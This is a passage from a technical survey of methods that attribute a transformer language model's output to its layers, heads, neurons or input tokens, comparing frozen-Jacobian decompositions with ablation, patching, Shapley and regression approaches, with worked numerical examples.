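Golden tested this on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on Phi 4, OLMo 2 and others in the appendix. In double-precision arithmetic, the reconstructed output differed from the real one by less than one part in $10^{13}$, which is a rounding error. Reconstructions with the ordinary Jacobian were far from the real output. The method relies on layers having no biases, as is the case in many open models. For Llama 3.2 3B and an input of eight tokens, the full set of matrices takes about 10 seconds to compute. Longer inputs require an approximation that computes only the largest singular values and their directions.

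That approximation loses little when a few directions account for most of the output, as they do in Golden's examples. He measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The earlier matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.0001, compared with 2 for the identity matrix of the same size. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The determinant would summarise such a matrix poorly, because it multiplies thousands of singular values, nearly all of which hardly affect the output.

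The directions are partly readable. Golden gave Llama 3.2 3B the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", for which the model's top prediction was "most", and looked for the tokens whose vectors lie closest to the main singular vectors. On the input side these included "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with others that had no clear connection to the text. On the output side they included "most" and "first".

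Golden uses the same procedure to compute a cumulative matrix from the model's input to each layer's output, and a separate matrix for each layer on its own. For a single input token, the cumulative matrix is the product of the individual layers' matrices up to that point, which makes it a composite operator in the sense of Liang and colleagues but with no fitting error. Longer inputs add extra terms because attention moves information between positions. The stable rank of the cumulative matrix falls steadily with depth, while that of the individual layers has a large peak near the end. In the early layers, the singular vectors don't correspond to intelligible words. In Qwen 3 14B, words related to bridges become clear around layer 25.

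All of this holds for one input at a time. A ReLU network keeps the same matrix throughout a cell, but a transformer's frozen factors change with any change in the input. Golden reports that the detached Jacobian is extremely different even a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem than it sounds, since a language model only receives the vectors of actual tokens rather than points in between. But each new sentence is also a different input and needs its own matrices. A claim about a block's general role therefore has to come from many of these matrices, and Golden suggests computing them across whole datasets as future work.

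### From a product to a sum of paths

A chain of frozen operators is still a product, and a product does not directly show how much each factor adds. Residual connections help with this. If the frozen operators for what two successive blocks add to their inputs are $J_1$ and $J_2$, the two blocks together give

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1 .$$

Each term is a path through the network. The input can skip both blocks, pass through either one alone, or pass through both. In the earlier example, the first block added half of its own input and the second added all of its own input, so the four paths carry 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which add up to the final value of 3.

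Veit and colleagues (2016) described residual image networks as collections of paths in this way, and Elhage and colleagues (2021) did the same for small attention-only transformers. Golden notes that their analysis did not cover MLPs or normalisation. Freezing the gates and denominators extends the analysis to complete language models.

With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ paths, one for each way of choosing which blocks to pass through. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP, so it has $2^{56}$ paths, or about 72 quadrillion. Only 56 of them pass through exactly one block, and 1,540 pass through exactly two. The paths can be divided further because, with fixed weights, an attention block's output is a sum with one term per head, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* writes it, and an MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron.

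The expansion adds up exactly, but it does not determine how to divide the joint term $J_2J_1$ between the two blocks. The term for the second block alone also depends on the first block. Suppose the input is 1, the first block adds 1, and the second block applies Swish to the resulting 2 and adds 1.762. The second block's frozen slope is 0.881, so the four paths contribute 1, 1, 0.881 and 0.881. The path through the second block alone skips the first block, but its slope would be 0.731 if the first block had not raised the value from 1 to 2.

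### Carrying a decomposition forward

We can work out how much of the output comes from each of a few sources without listing all 72 quadrillion paths, which would be impossible. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's internal vectors into parts and runs the parts through the remaining layers side by side. Each part can represent an input token, an attention head, a neuron or a direction in the internal space. At every stage, the parts add up to the vector the model computed.

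In a normalisation layer, each part gets divided by the root mean square of the whole vector. In an attention layer, each part passes through the head with the original attention weights. The MLP needs another rule. Each neuron there produces a number, its activation, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the output. DePass keeps the activation fixed and divides the neuron's output among the parts. If $a_m$ is what part $m$ contributes to the neuron's input, then its share is

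$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}} .$$

After the last layer, the method multiplies each part by the output weights for a given word, and the results add up to that word's logit. The model converts this score into a probability. For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris", the logit is 17.12. "Capital" contributes 8.94 and "France" 5.06, and the other tokens contribute between −0.30 and 1.20 each.

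The softmax rule for neurons is not linear, and it can credit a part that had no effect on the neuron. Suppose two parts contribute 2 and 0 to the input of a ReLU neuron, so its activation is 2. The rule gives the parts shares of 88% and 12%, so the second part gets credit for 0.24. The scores also depend on how the tokens are grouped. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the model splits "Catalonia" into two tokens, which score 6.16 and 1.27, for a sum of 7.43. If the method treats the word as one part from the start, the word scores 6.38. The total logit is about 26.2 either way, so the difference goes to the other words. Under a frozen linear map, the word's score would equal the sum of its tokens' scores.

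In one test of the scores, Hong and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens from prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The prompts included factual ones, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. On Llama 2 13B, deleting these tokens lowered the probability more than deleting the tokens ranked highest by gradient-based or attention-based methods. When they kept only the top tokens and deleted the rest, the methods were about equal, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

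A second test measured how well DePass could counter false information in the prompt. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in the model's internal vectors, used DePass to trace the classifier's signal back to input tokens, and masked the tokens that contributed most. On one set of factual questions, Llama 2 7B answered 57.5% correctly with no added information and 10.2% after reading a false statement. Masking with DePass raised accuracy to 43.1%. Accuracy reached 25.7% with TACS, an earlier method that masks tokens based on the classifier's output for each token's own internal vector. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were both Qwen 2 models on the TruthfulQA dataset.

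They also scored attention heads and neurons in Llama 2 7B, the kind of component the credit question is about. Switching off the top-scoring ones reduced accuracy more sharply than switching off those chosen by activation size or by activation times gradient. Together these tests are much better evidence than Liang and colleagues offered for block credit. The tests support the ranking of components more strongly than they support the sizes of the scores.

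### Linear paths by replacement or by design

To make the MLPs linear, recent work on *attribution graphs* replaces them with transcoders. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each active feature adds a multiple of its own fixed vector. If the attention weights and normalisation factors are also held fixed, the input of a later feature depends linearly on the activations of earlier ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting graphs, in which the nodes are features and the edges carry attribution weights. The weight of an edge can be the earlier feature's activation times an entry of a Jacobian.

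The nodes are easier to interpret than neurons, but the decomposition is no longer exact because the transcoder only approximates the MLP. Palit and colleagues built one graph to explain the word that Gemma 2 2B generates next and another to explain the score of a classifier that detects toxic content inside the model, then tested both by ablation. Removing the features found only in the toxicity graph lowered the classifier's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the generated word. Removing the features found only in the other graph changed the word every time and moved the score by less than 1. An approximate decomposition can therefore identify components with distinct effects. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features specific to the classifier changed the generated word in 25% of cases.

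Heinsen (2022), in *An Algorithm for Routing Vectors in Sequences*, builds the credit into the network instead of recovering it afterwards. His layers take a list of input vectors and compute a new list of output vectors. Every input $i$ proposes a vector $V_{ij}$ for every output $j$, and the layer mixes the proposals:

$$x_j = \sum_i \varphi_{ij} V_{ij}, \qquad \varphi_{ij} = \beta^{\text{use}}_{ij}D^{\text{use}}_{ij} - \beta^{\text{ign}}_{ij}D^{\text{ign}}_{ij}.$$

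$D^{\text{use}}_{ij}$ is the share of input $i$ that output $j$ uses, and $D^{\text{ign}}_{ij}$ is the share it ignores. The $\beta$ values are the benefit of using an input and the penalty for ignoring it. The shares start out equal, and over several rounds more of each input goes to the outputs that best predict it. If an output uses 80% of an input and ignores 20%, with $\beta$ values of 1 and 0.5, the coefficient is $1 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.7$.

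A layer's coefficients form a credit matrix. Heinsen describes these credits as additive and says that, under certain conditions, they can be composed without reference to the data transformations. Multiplying the credit matrices of successive layers then gives end-to-end credit. For example, two inputs might have first-layer coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 for one intermediate vector, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. If the next layer weights the two intermediate vectors equally, the inputs' end-to-end credits are 0.45 and 0.55. Heinsen reports that end-to-end credits for text and image classifiers were interpretable.

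These matrices are much smaller than frozen operators, with one number for each pair of vectors instead of a whole matrix, but they leave out the proposals themselves. Suppose an output mixes two proposals, the numbers 1 and 20, with coefficients 0.9 and 0.1. The first input gets nine times the credit of the second, even though it adds only 0.9 to the output and the second adds 2. Heinsen's credit is also only available for networks that contain his routing layers.

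### Many exact maps for the same input

Golden's reconstruction error is so small that the detached Jacobian may seem to be the one correct account of what the model did. But matching one output is a weak requirement. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors have 3,072 entries, so the matrix for a single token has about 9.4 million. Reproducing one output vector imposes 3,072 conditions on them. Infinitely many matrices satisfy $Mx=y$ for a single pair $x$ and $y$, and one of them needs no knowledge of the network beyond the pair itself:

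$$M = \frac{y\,x^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}, \qquad Mx = y\,\frac{x^{\mathsf T}x}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = y .$$

With several tokens, we can also divide $y$ among them however we like, build a matrix of this kind for each one, and still reconstruct $y$ exactly. For example, we could attribute all of $y$ to the first token.

This trivial matrix also has the other properties that Golden found in the detached Jacobian. Its stable rank is exactly 1, and its singular vectors point along the input and the output, so they would decode to the input token and the predicted token respectively. Golden did not build these properties into the detached Jacobian, so finding them there is informative about the models. But they cannot confirm that the decomposition is right, because a matrix built from only the input and output has them too.

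Golden also used the matrices to steer models, and considers the success of this a validation. He computed the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the vectors of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the same layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. He describes these as pilot results and gives one example for each of three models. The trivial matrix would probably have a similar effect, because it turns a new vector into a multiple of the layer's original output for "The Golden Gate", and adding such stored vectors is a well-known way to steer a model.

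The best reply to this objection is that frozen operators are built from the trained weights and the factors that the model computed, in the order in which it used them, so they are not arbitrary solutions of $Mx=y$. In the attention example, the values were 4 and 8, the weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the output 5. If the first value changes to 6 and the weights stay the same, the output becomes 6.5, as the frozen map predicts. The trivial map, which is constructed to match only the original input and output, has coefficients 0.25 and 0.5 and predicts 5.5. The frozen map is right for any change that leaves the frozen factors alone.

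This reply rules out the trivial matrix, but it can leave more than one candidate. For example, the architecture of a gated MLP allows several choices. If a layer has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $\text{Swish}(a)\cdot b$, then its output at $a=1$ and $b=2$ is 1.462.

| Treatment | Coefficients for $(a,b)$ | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate, $\text{Swish}(a)$ | (0, 0.731) | 0 | 1.462 |
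| Freeze $b$ and the factor inside Swish | (1.462, 0) | 1.462 | 0 |
| Give half to each branch | (0.731, 0.366) | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Trivial matrix | (0.292, 0.585) | 0.292 | 1.170 |

All four rows reproduce the output exactly, and the first three use only factors that the network computes. The first row is Golden's method. The equal split comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a score backward from the output to the input. According to *RelP* (2025), which adapts it to language models, the total score must stay the same at every layer. A product breaks this rule if both factors get full credit, as in the earlier example, where the two weights received 12 between them for an output of 6. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore halves the gradients that pass through the product. Like Golden's method, this leaves the forward computation unchanged.

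The first row attributes the whole output to the value branch, even if the gate detects a particular word and the value is nearly the same for every input. One argument for this attribution is that the gate only controls how much of the value gets through, so the content comes from the value branch. But both branches are linear functions of the same input before Swish is applied to one of them, and multiplication is symmetric in its two factors.

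Hong and colleagues' appendix shows how much such choices matter by comparing three rules for dividing a neuron's output: the softmax rule, a rule that subtracts the smallest contribution before computing the shares, and a rule that divides the output in proportion to what each part contributed to the neuron. For a neuron with an ordinary activation function, the proportional rule amounts to freezing its slope, as Golden does. Each rule divides the same output, so the total doesn't change. On factual prompts with Llama 2 7B, removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% under the softmax rule, 64.8% under the subtraction rule, and 59.4% under the proportional rule.

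The frozen linear rule did worst in this comparison, even though the softmax rule gives credit to parts that had no effect on a neuron. The test covers one model and one dataset, and it ranks tokens, not blocks. Hong and colleagues describe their rule as heuristic in origin and justify it by these results. They could not have chosen it for its exactness, since all three rules reconstruct the output equally well. The test distinguished the rules by deleting tokens and running the model again.

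## Measuring contribution by changing components instead

If deleting components and rerunning the model can show which decomposition to trust, it could also replace the decomposition. Researchers who take this view score a component by its causal effect in the real, nonlinear network.

### The case for intervening

A causal effect has a definite value once we specify the change. The gated MLP above had an output of $\text{Swish}(a)\cdot b = 1.462$ and at least four exact ways to divide it between $a$ and $b$. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so each has a causal effect of 1.462, and we don't need a rule for sharing the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) similarly argues that the various rules for layer-wise relevance propagation give different scores, with no way to say which rule is better, whereas the effect of a replacement has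 a causal meaning.

Causal effects also suit repair, the purpose that led Liang and colleagues to the credit question. Repairing a network changes it, and the changed network will compute new attention weights, gates and normalisation factors, but a frozen operator holds these at their old values.

A decomposition can also give high credit to components that have little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues found this with their own method, which holds attention weights and activations fixed and traces credit back from the output. In GPT-2 small, components in the earliest layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task, much as a bias term would. The components that earlier interventions had identified as important lost most of their credit on matched prompts without the task. Scores from a single prompt do not show which components' credit depends on the task.

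### Replacing one component's output

Let $L(x)$ measure the network's behaviour on input $x$, for instance as the log-probability of the correct answer, and let $n(x)$ be the value that component $n$ computes. Replacing that value with $v$ and running the later components again changes the measure by

$$\Delta_n = L(x \mid n \leftarrow v) - L(x).$$

Zero ablation sets $v$ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average value over a dataset. Counterfactual ablation, or activation patching, sets it to $n(x')$, the component's value on a reference input $x'$. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". If replacing a component's value on the Barcelona prompt with its value on the Beijing prompt makes "Spain" less likely, the component carries information that distinguishes the two cities.

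The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose a component outputs 5 on the current input, 4.8 on average and 1 on the reference input, and the later layers double its output. Zeroing the component lowers the final output by 10, substituting the mean lowers it by 0.4, and substituting the reference value lowers it by 8. Mean ablation has a small effect here because it removes only the 0.2 by which the component's output exceeds its average.

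For $N$ components and one input, zero ablation takes $N+1$ forward passes: one normal pass and one for each component. Counterfactual ablation needs one more, for the reference input. Mean ablation also needs a pass over the dataset to compute the averages, which we can reuse for every later input. Scoring the 56 attention and MLP blocks of Llama 3.2 3B by zeroing therefore takes 57 passes. Testing individual neurons takes far more. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion components to test if each neuron counts separately at each position.

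We can also do the reverse, called denoising, by running the network on the reference input and inserting one component's value from the original run. This tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, not whether it is necessary. The two directions can give different results. For example, two components could both output 1 on the original input and 0 on the reference input. If the network outputs the larger of the two values, replacing either one in the original run does nothing, but inserting either one into the reference run restores the output completely. If the network outputs the smaller value, the results are reversed.

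### Replacing one connection

Path patching changes what one component passes to another, and leaves everything else that it feeds alone. To test the connection from $u$ to $v$, we run the original and reference inputs and store their values. We then recompute $v$ with $u$'s reference value in its input and every other part of that input unchanged. In a network with residual connections, $v$ reads a sum $r$ to which $u$ has added its output, so the calculation is

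$$v' = v\big(r - u(x) + u(x')\big), \qquad \Delta_{u\to v} = L(x \mid v \leftarrow v') - L(x).$$

In the earlier residual example, zeroing the first block's output everywhere lowered the final output from 3 to 2. If we zero it only in what the second block receives, the second block adds 1 instead of 1.5, so the final output falls by 0.5. Zeroing it only in the final sum also lowers the final output by 0.5. These two effects add up to the full drop of 1 because the blocks are linear. In a nonlinear network, the effects of separate paths need not add up to the total effect.

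Chen and colleagues describe a well-known use of the method by Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Some heads copy a name to the output. Path patching showed that other heads suppress the repeated name by changing the copying heads' queries, which changes the word those heads attend to. Golden's analysis holds attention weights fixed, so it leaves out this effect.

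The extra detail takes much more computation, since each connection needs its own run through the later layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so testing every head takes 144 replacements. Testing every connection from a head to a head in a later layer takes 9,504, and three times as many if we test queries, keys and values separately.

### Averaging over subsets

Removing components one at a time can miss how they work together. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of two neurons where removing either one alone hurts performance but removing both does not. Testing them one at a time would make each look essential.

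Their solution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a group's reward among its members. If $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are working, component $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}} .$$

This is the same as adding the components one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in performance when $i$ is added. The formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions. A component that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable components get equal scores, and a component's score for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its scores for each. The scores must also add up to the difference in performance between the whole network and one with every component removed.

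The sum has $2^{N-1}$ terms. Inception-v3, an image classifier in which Ghorbani and Zou scored 17,216 filters, would require a number of evaluations with more than 5,000 digits. They make three approximations:

- They sample random orders. One order takes about $N$ evaluations and gives one measurement for every component.
- They remove components from the full network in the sampled order, and once performance falls below a threshold, they count all further removals as having no effect.
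- They look only for the top 100 filters, and stop sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside that group.

On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, but with the third approximation most filters needed fewer than 10,000. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses random sampling and the same kind of early stopping.

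Ghorbani and Zou removed filters from Inception-v3 by fixing each filter's output at its mean, which keeps the average signal to later layers the same. Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores cut accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

The threshold also changes what the score means. In a random order, half of the measurements come from networks missing at least half of their components, and such networks barely function. The approximation ignores these cases, so it mostly measures what a component does in a network that still works, which is arguably more useful.

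### Regressing the output on the components that remain

Shah and colleagues developed COAR (component attribution via regression), which avoids heavily damaged networks by removing only a small, fixed share of the components at a time. For one input, COAR repeatedly picks a random subset, sets its weights to zero, runs the network and stores the output. It then fits a linear model to the results:

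$$f(k) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i k_i ,$$

where $k_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is present and 0 if it has been zeroed. The coefficient $w_i$ is the component's score on that input. For classifiers, the output is the margin, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

To test the scores, Shah and colleagues zeroed new random subsets of components and compared the outputs with the predictions. The table gives the average correlation between the two when the test subsets were the same size as those used for fitting.

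| Network | Components | Share zeroed | Forward passes per input | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (small images) | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 (short stories) | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 (yes/no questions) | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.65 means the linear prediction accounts for about 42% of the variation between subsets, and 0.85 means about 72%. With a fifth of the passes, the correlation for the small classifier fell only from about 0.70 to 0.65. Predictions also got slightly worse for larger subsets, with the correlation falling from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share rose from 10% to 15%.

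On ResNet-50, scores from removing one filter at a time reached a correlation of only 0.34, even though each score was an exact measurement. A formula by Kramár and colleagues suggests why. Let $\sigma_{ij}$ be the extra effect of ablating $i$ and $j$ together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. If we ablate every component with probability $p$, and components interact only in pairs, the average difference between runs with $i$ ablated and runs with $i$ intact is

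$$\Delta_i + p\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma_{ij}.$$

COAR's regression estimates nearly the same quantity, with the opposite sign. With 2,306 filters and $p = 0.1$, an interaction of only 0.005 with each of the other filters adds up to a shift of 1.15. So a filter can seem unimportant when all the others are intact but matter a great deal when a tenth of them are missing.

COAR's model is linear in which components are present, not in their inputs, so it can be inexact even when every block is linear. In the residual example, the output is 3 with both blocks, 1.5 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 1 with neither. An additive model could fit these outputs exactly only if $3+1$ equalled $1.5+2$, so even the best fit misses each output by 0.125. Conversely, COAR's model would be exact for the two-unit block that computes $|x|$, because the block's output on any given input is the sum of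 its units' outputs. The best single matrix for that block was 0. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model is misspecified for modern networks and justify it by the accuracy of its predictions.

They also used the scores to repair a network. They trained a classifier on data in which images of aeroplanes often contained a small blue square. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. Using ten pairs of images with and without the square, they selected 25 filters, about 1% of the total, and set them to zero. This raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on images without it by at most one percentage point. They note that zeroing is a crude way to edit a network, but the result is directly relevant to finding where to repair one.

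### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a replacement without running it. It multiplies the change in the component's value by the gradient of the output measure:

$$\Delta_n \approx \big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_n L(x).$$

If $n$ is the output of block $i$ in a chain of $m$ blocks with final output $y$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_n L = J_{i+1}^{\mathsf T}\,J_{i+2}^{\mathsf T}\cdots J_m^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_y L .$$

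The estimate predicts the result of an intervention using a composite linear operator, the product of all the later blocks' Jacobians. Two forward passes give the values on the two inputs, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so the number of passes does not depend on the number of components.

The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can give a poor estimate when a replacement is large. For example, if a head divides its attention between two words, the weight on the first word is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between their scores. When $d$ is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If a replacement changes $d$ to $-2$, the weight falls by 0.878, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.020, about 45 times too small. Kramár and colleagues found many such errors among queries and keys. Their improved version, AtP\*, recomputes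 the attention weights with the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only from there on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less than two extra forward passes.

Cancellation causes another kind of error. A component may raise the output directly by 10 and lower it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is $-9.9$, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.1. AtP\* reduces this risk by repeating the backward pass with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averaging the absolute estimates. In a 24-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. AtP\* divides the sum by 23 rather than 24, which gives 0.53. This is still too low, but it makes the component less likely to be missed.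 The correction requires one additional backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest effects, including the passes used to check each candidate by actually replacing it. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than any alternative they tried, and AtP\* usually needed fewer still. The cancellation fix helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to be specific to one prompt.

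These results concern rankings. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how close the estimated effects were to the real ones, and they tested neurons and parts of attention heads, not whole layers. They expect the method to be less reliable for larger components, such as the blocks that Liang and colleagues rank, because replacing a whole layer is a bigger change with more room for nonlinear effects. For large components, Kramár and colleagues also pass on Neel Nanda's recommendation to hold the denominator in normalisation layers fixed, as Golden does.

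Integrated gradients deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the old value to the new one:

$$\Delta_n = \big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\mathsf T}\int_0^1 \nabla_n L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x)+t\,(n(x')-n(x))\big)\,dt .$$

This is exact, and a few points along the line often suffice. In the attention example, four evenly spaced points give a fall of 0.890, compared with the actual 0.878. But the calculation takes several passes for each component, while replacing the component takes only one. Moving all the components in a layer together saves time, but their scores then add up to the effect of replacing the layer and no longer give each component's own effect. Shah and colleagues tested two methods based on integrated gradients on three image classifiers. In all three, both methods correlated poorly with the effects of zeroing random subsets of components.

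More recent results in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* show that the averaging can help considerably with large changes. The paper ranks input tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and zeroes their embeddings, the vectors that enter the model. One of its comparison methods multiplies each embedding by the gradient, which amounts to attribution patching with a baseline of zero. The score below is higher if zeroing the top tokens weakens the correct answer and keeping only those tokens preserves it.

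| Ranking method | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times embedding | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, the single gradient barely did better than chance on two of the three datasets. These results show that the method's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the change and on where it occurs. They do not contradict the good results for neurons, because zeroing an embedding is a large change at the start of the network.

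### Objections to intervention

The most obvious objection is that the score depends on the baseline. The baseline is arguably part of the question, and a well-chosen reference input makes that question precise but also narrow. Both the Barcelona prompt and the Beijing prompt ask for a country, so a component that detects only this request has the same value in both and an effect of zero, however necessary it is. Chen and colleagues add that some prompts have no suitable counterpart. Sometimes the choice of baseline matters less. When Shah and colleagues halved the filters' activations in their small classifier instead of zeroing them, they obtained similar scores, which also predicted the effects of zeroing.

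Altered networks may also be in states that they never reach in normal use. If so, the measurement describes how the network breaks rather than how it works. Halving activations, a milder change than zeroing them, kept the small classifier's outputs close to their original values even with 30% of the components altered. For most fractions between 1% and 40%, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was above 0.75. Counterfactual ablation uses only values that the component really produces, but it combines them with values from another input, and that combination may never occur in normal use. Shah and colleagues accept the problem and define their goal as predicting the altered network's outputs. That is reasonable for someone who intends to edit the network by ablation, but it is not enough for someone who wants to know fully how the unaltered network produced its output.

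Finally, later components may compensate for the change. Suppose one head adds 2 to the correct answer's logit, and removing it activates a backup that adds 1.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, which is the head's causal effect. As Kramár and colleagues point out, activation patching therefore ranks some components lower than a measure of their direct effect on the output would.

A score of 0.5 correctly predicts the result of deleting the head, but it is too low as a measure of the head's share of the original output. Methods that remove several components at once give the head a higher score, because they sometimes remove the backup too. With 5% of components missing, the backup is missing in only one run in twenty, so COAR would raise the head's score from 0.5 to just under 0.58. An exact Shapley value would raise it further, because the backup is absent from half of the subsets it averages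 over.

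## How much error a fixed matrix introduces

Block credit scores describe the network only if the fitted matrices behave roughly as the blocks do. Ablation doesn't depend on this approximation, because it runs the real network, including its nonlinear parts. Algebra shows how the errors of individual matrices combine in a composite operator, but the size of those errors has to be measured. Several groups have done this, often by replacing real layers with fitted matrices.

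### From block errors to the composite error

Let $x_0$ be an input and $x_i$ the actual output of block $i$. The block's local error is $r_i = x_i - K_i x_{i-1}$, the amount by which its matrix misses when it receives the block's real input. The error of the whole chain up to block $i$ is $e_i = x_i - K_i\cdots K_1x_0$. If we subtract and add $K_i x_{i-1}$, this becomes

$$e_i = (x_i - K_i x_{i-1}) + K_i\,(x_{i-1} - K_{i-1}\cdots K_1x_0) = r_i + K_i e_{i-1}.$$

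Each matrix transforms the error from the earlier blocks, and its own local error comes on top. Since $e_0 = 0$, applying this rule $m$ times gives

$$x_m - K_m\cdots K_1x_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} K_m\cdots K_{i+1}\,(x_i - K_i x_{i-1}).$$

For $i=m$ there are no later matrices, so the last local error enters unchanged.

Suppose one block turns 1 into 3 and the next turns 3 into 5, with fitted slopes of 2.4 and 1.5. The local errors are $3-2.4=0.6$ and $5-4.5=0.5$. The composite operator predicts $1.5\times2.4=3.6$, which is too low by 1.4, and the formula gives the same error, $1.5\times0.6+0.5=1.4$. If the second block's real output were 3.6, its local error would be $-0.9$, which would cancel the first block's error after the second slope scaled it to $0.9$. The composite operator would then be exactly right on this input even though both factors were wrong. So even if Liang and colleagues had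 shown that $Kx$ predicts the network's output well, the factors they score could still be inaccurate.

To limit the composite error, we need the norm $\lVert K_i\rVert$, which here means the largest singular value of $K_i$, the most by which it can lengthen a vector. The identity implies

$$\lVert e_m\rVert \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert K_m\rVert\cdots\lVert K_{i+1}\rVert\,\lVert r_i\rVert .$$

Suppose there are ten blocks, every norm is 1.5, and every local error has length 0.01. The bound is

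$$0.01\,(1+1.5+\dots+1.5^9)=0.01\cdot\frac{1.5^{10}-1}{0.5}\approx1.13,$$

more than a hundred times the error of a single block. The first block alone accounts for 0.38 of this, because nine later matrices can each stretch its error. With norms of 1 the bound would be 0.10, and with norms of 0.5 it would be 0.02. These are worst cases, which occur only if every local error points in the direction that the later matrices stretch most.

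The formula uses local errors at the inputs the blocks actually receive. A matrix that fits well on other inputs can still have large errors on these, which is a problem for Liang and colleagues' procedure of feeding a block its own output. Frozen operators have no local error on the input they come from, but the formula applies to them on any other input.

### Small image classifiers

Aswani and colleagues replaced layers one at a time in two small classifiers. They fit a linear operator to the states of the ten layers they had inserted, substituted its prediction for the original layer's output, and ran the rest of the network normally.

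The MNIST network originally classified 97.2% of test images correctly. Without delay coordinates, accuracy fell to 66.7% when the first hidden layer was replaced (the paper also gives 63.5%) and to 28.2% when the last was replaced. With ten delays, the figures were 92.0% and 95.8%. Replacing the second hidden layer gave 94.8%. The other network, which classifies points in the Yin-Yang dataset by their position in a yin-yang symbol, was originally 98.4% accurate. Its three replacements gave 91.3%, 75.8% and 97.3%, so the quality of the substitute varies a good deal between layers.

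The two-unit block that computes $|x|$ shows why extra states can help so much. On inputs of $-2$ and $2$, the best matrix acting on $x$ alone is 0. If the regression also receives the ReLU of $x$, the fit becomes exact everywhere:

$$|x| = \begin{pmatrix}-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The delayed states in Aswani and colleagues' experiment probably help in a similar way. They are outputs of the inserted ReLU layers, so they are nonlinear functions of the layer's input, and training has moved them towards the layer's output. The fitted linear operator therefore acts on states that already reflect much of the nonlinear computation.

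The results without delays give reason to doubt the accuracy of Liang and colleagues' method, which also uses the state itself as its only observable. They don't prove that its matrices are equally inaccurate. The operator without delays had to describe the steps between the inserted layers, whereas Liang and colleagues fit their matrices to states they generate by repeated feeding. The networks also differ, and the Yin-Yang results show that a method can work well for one layer and badly for the next.

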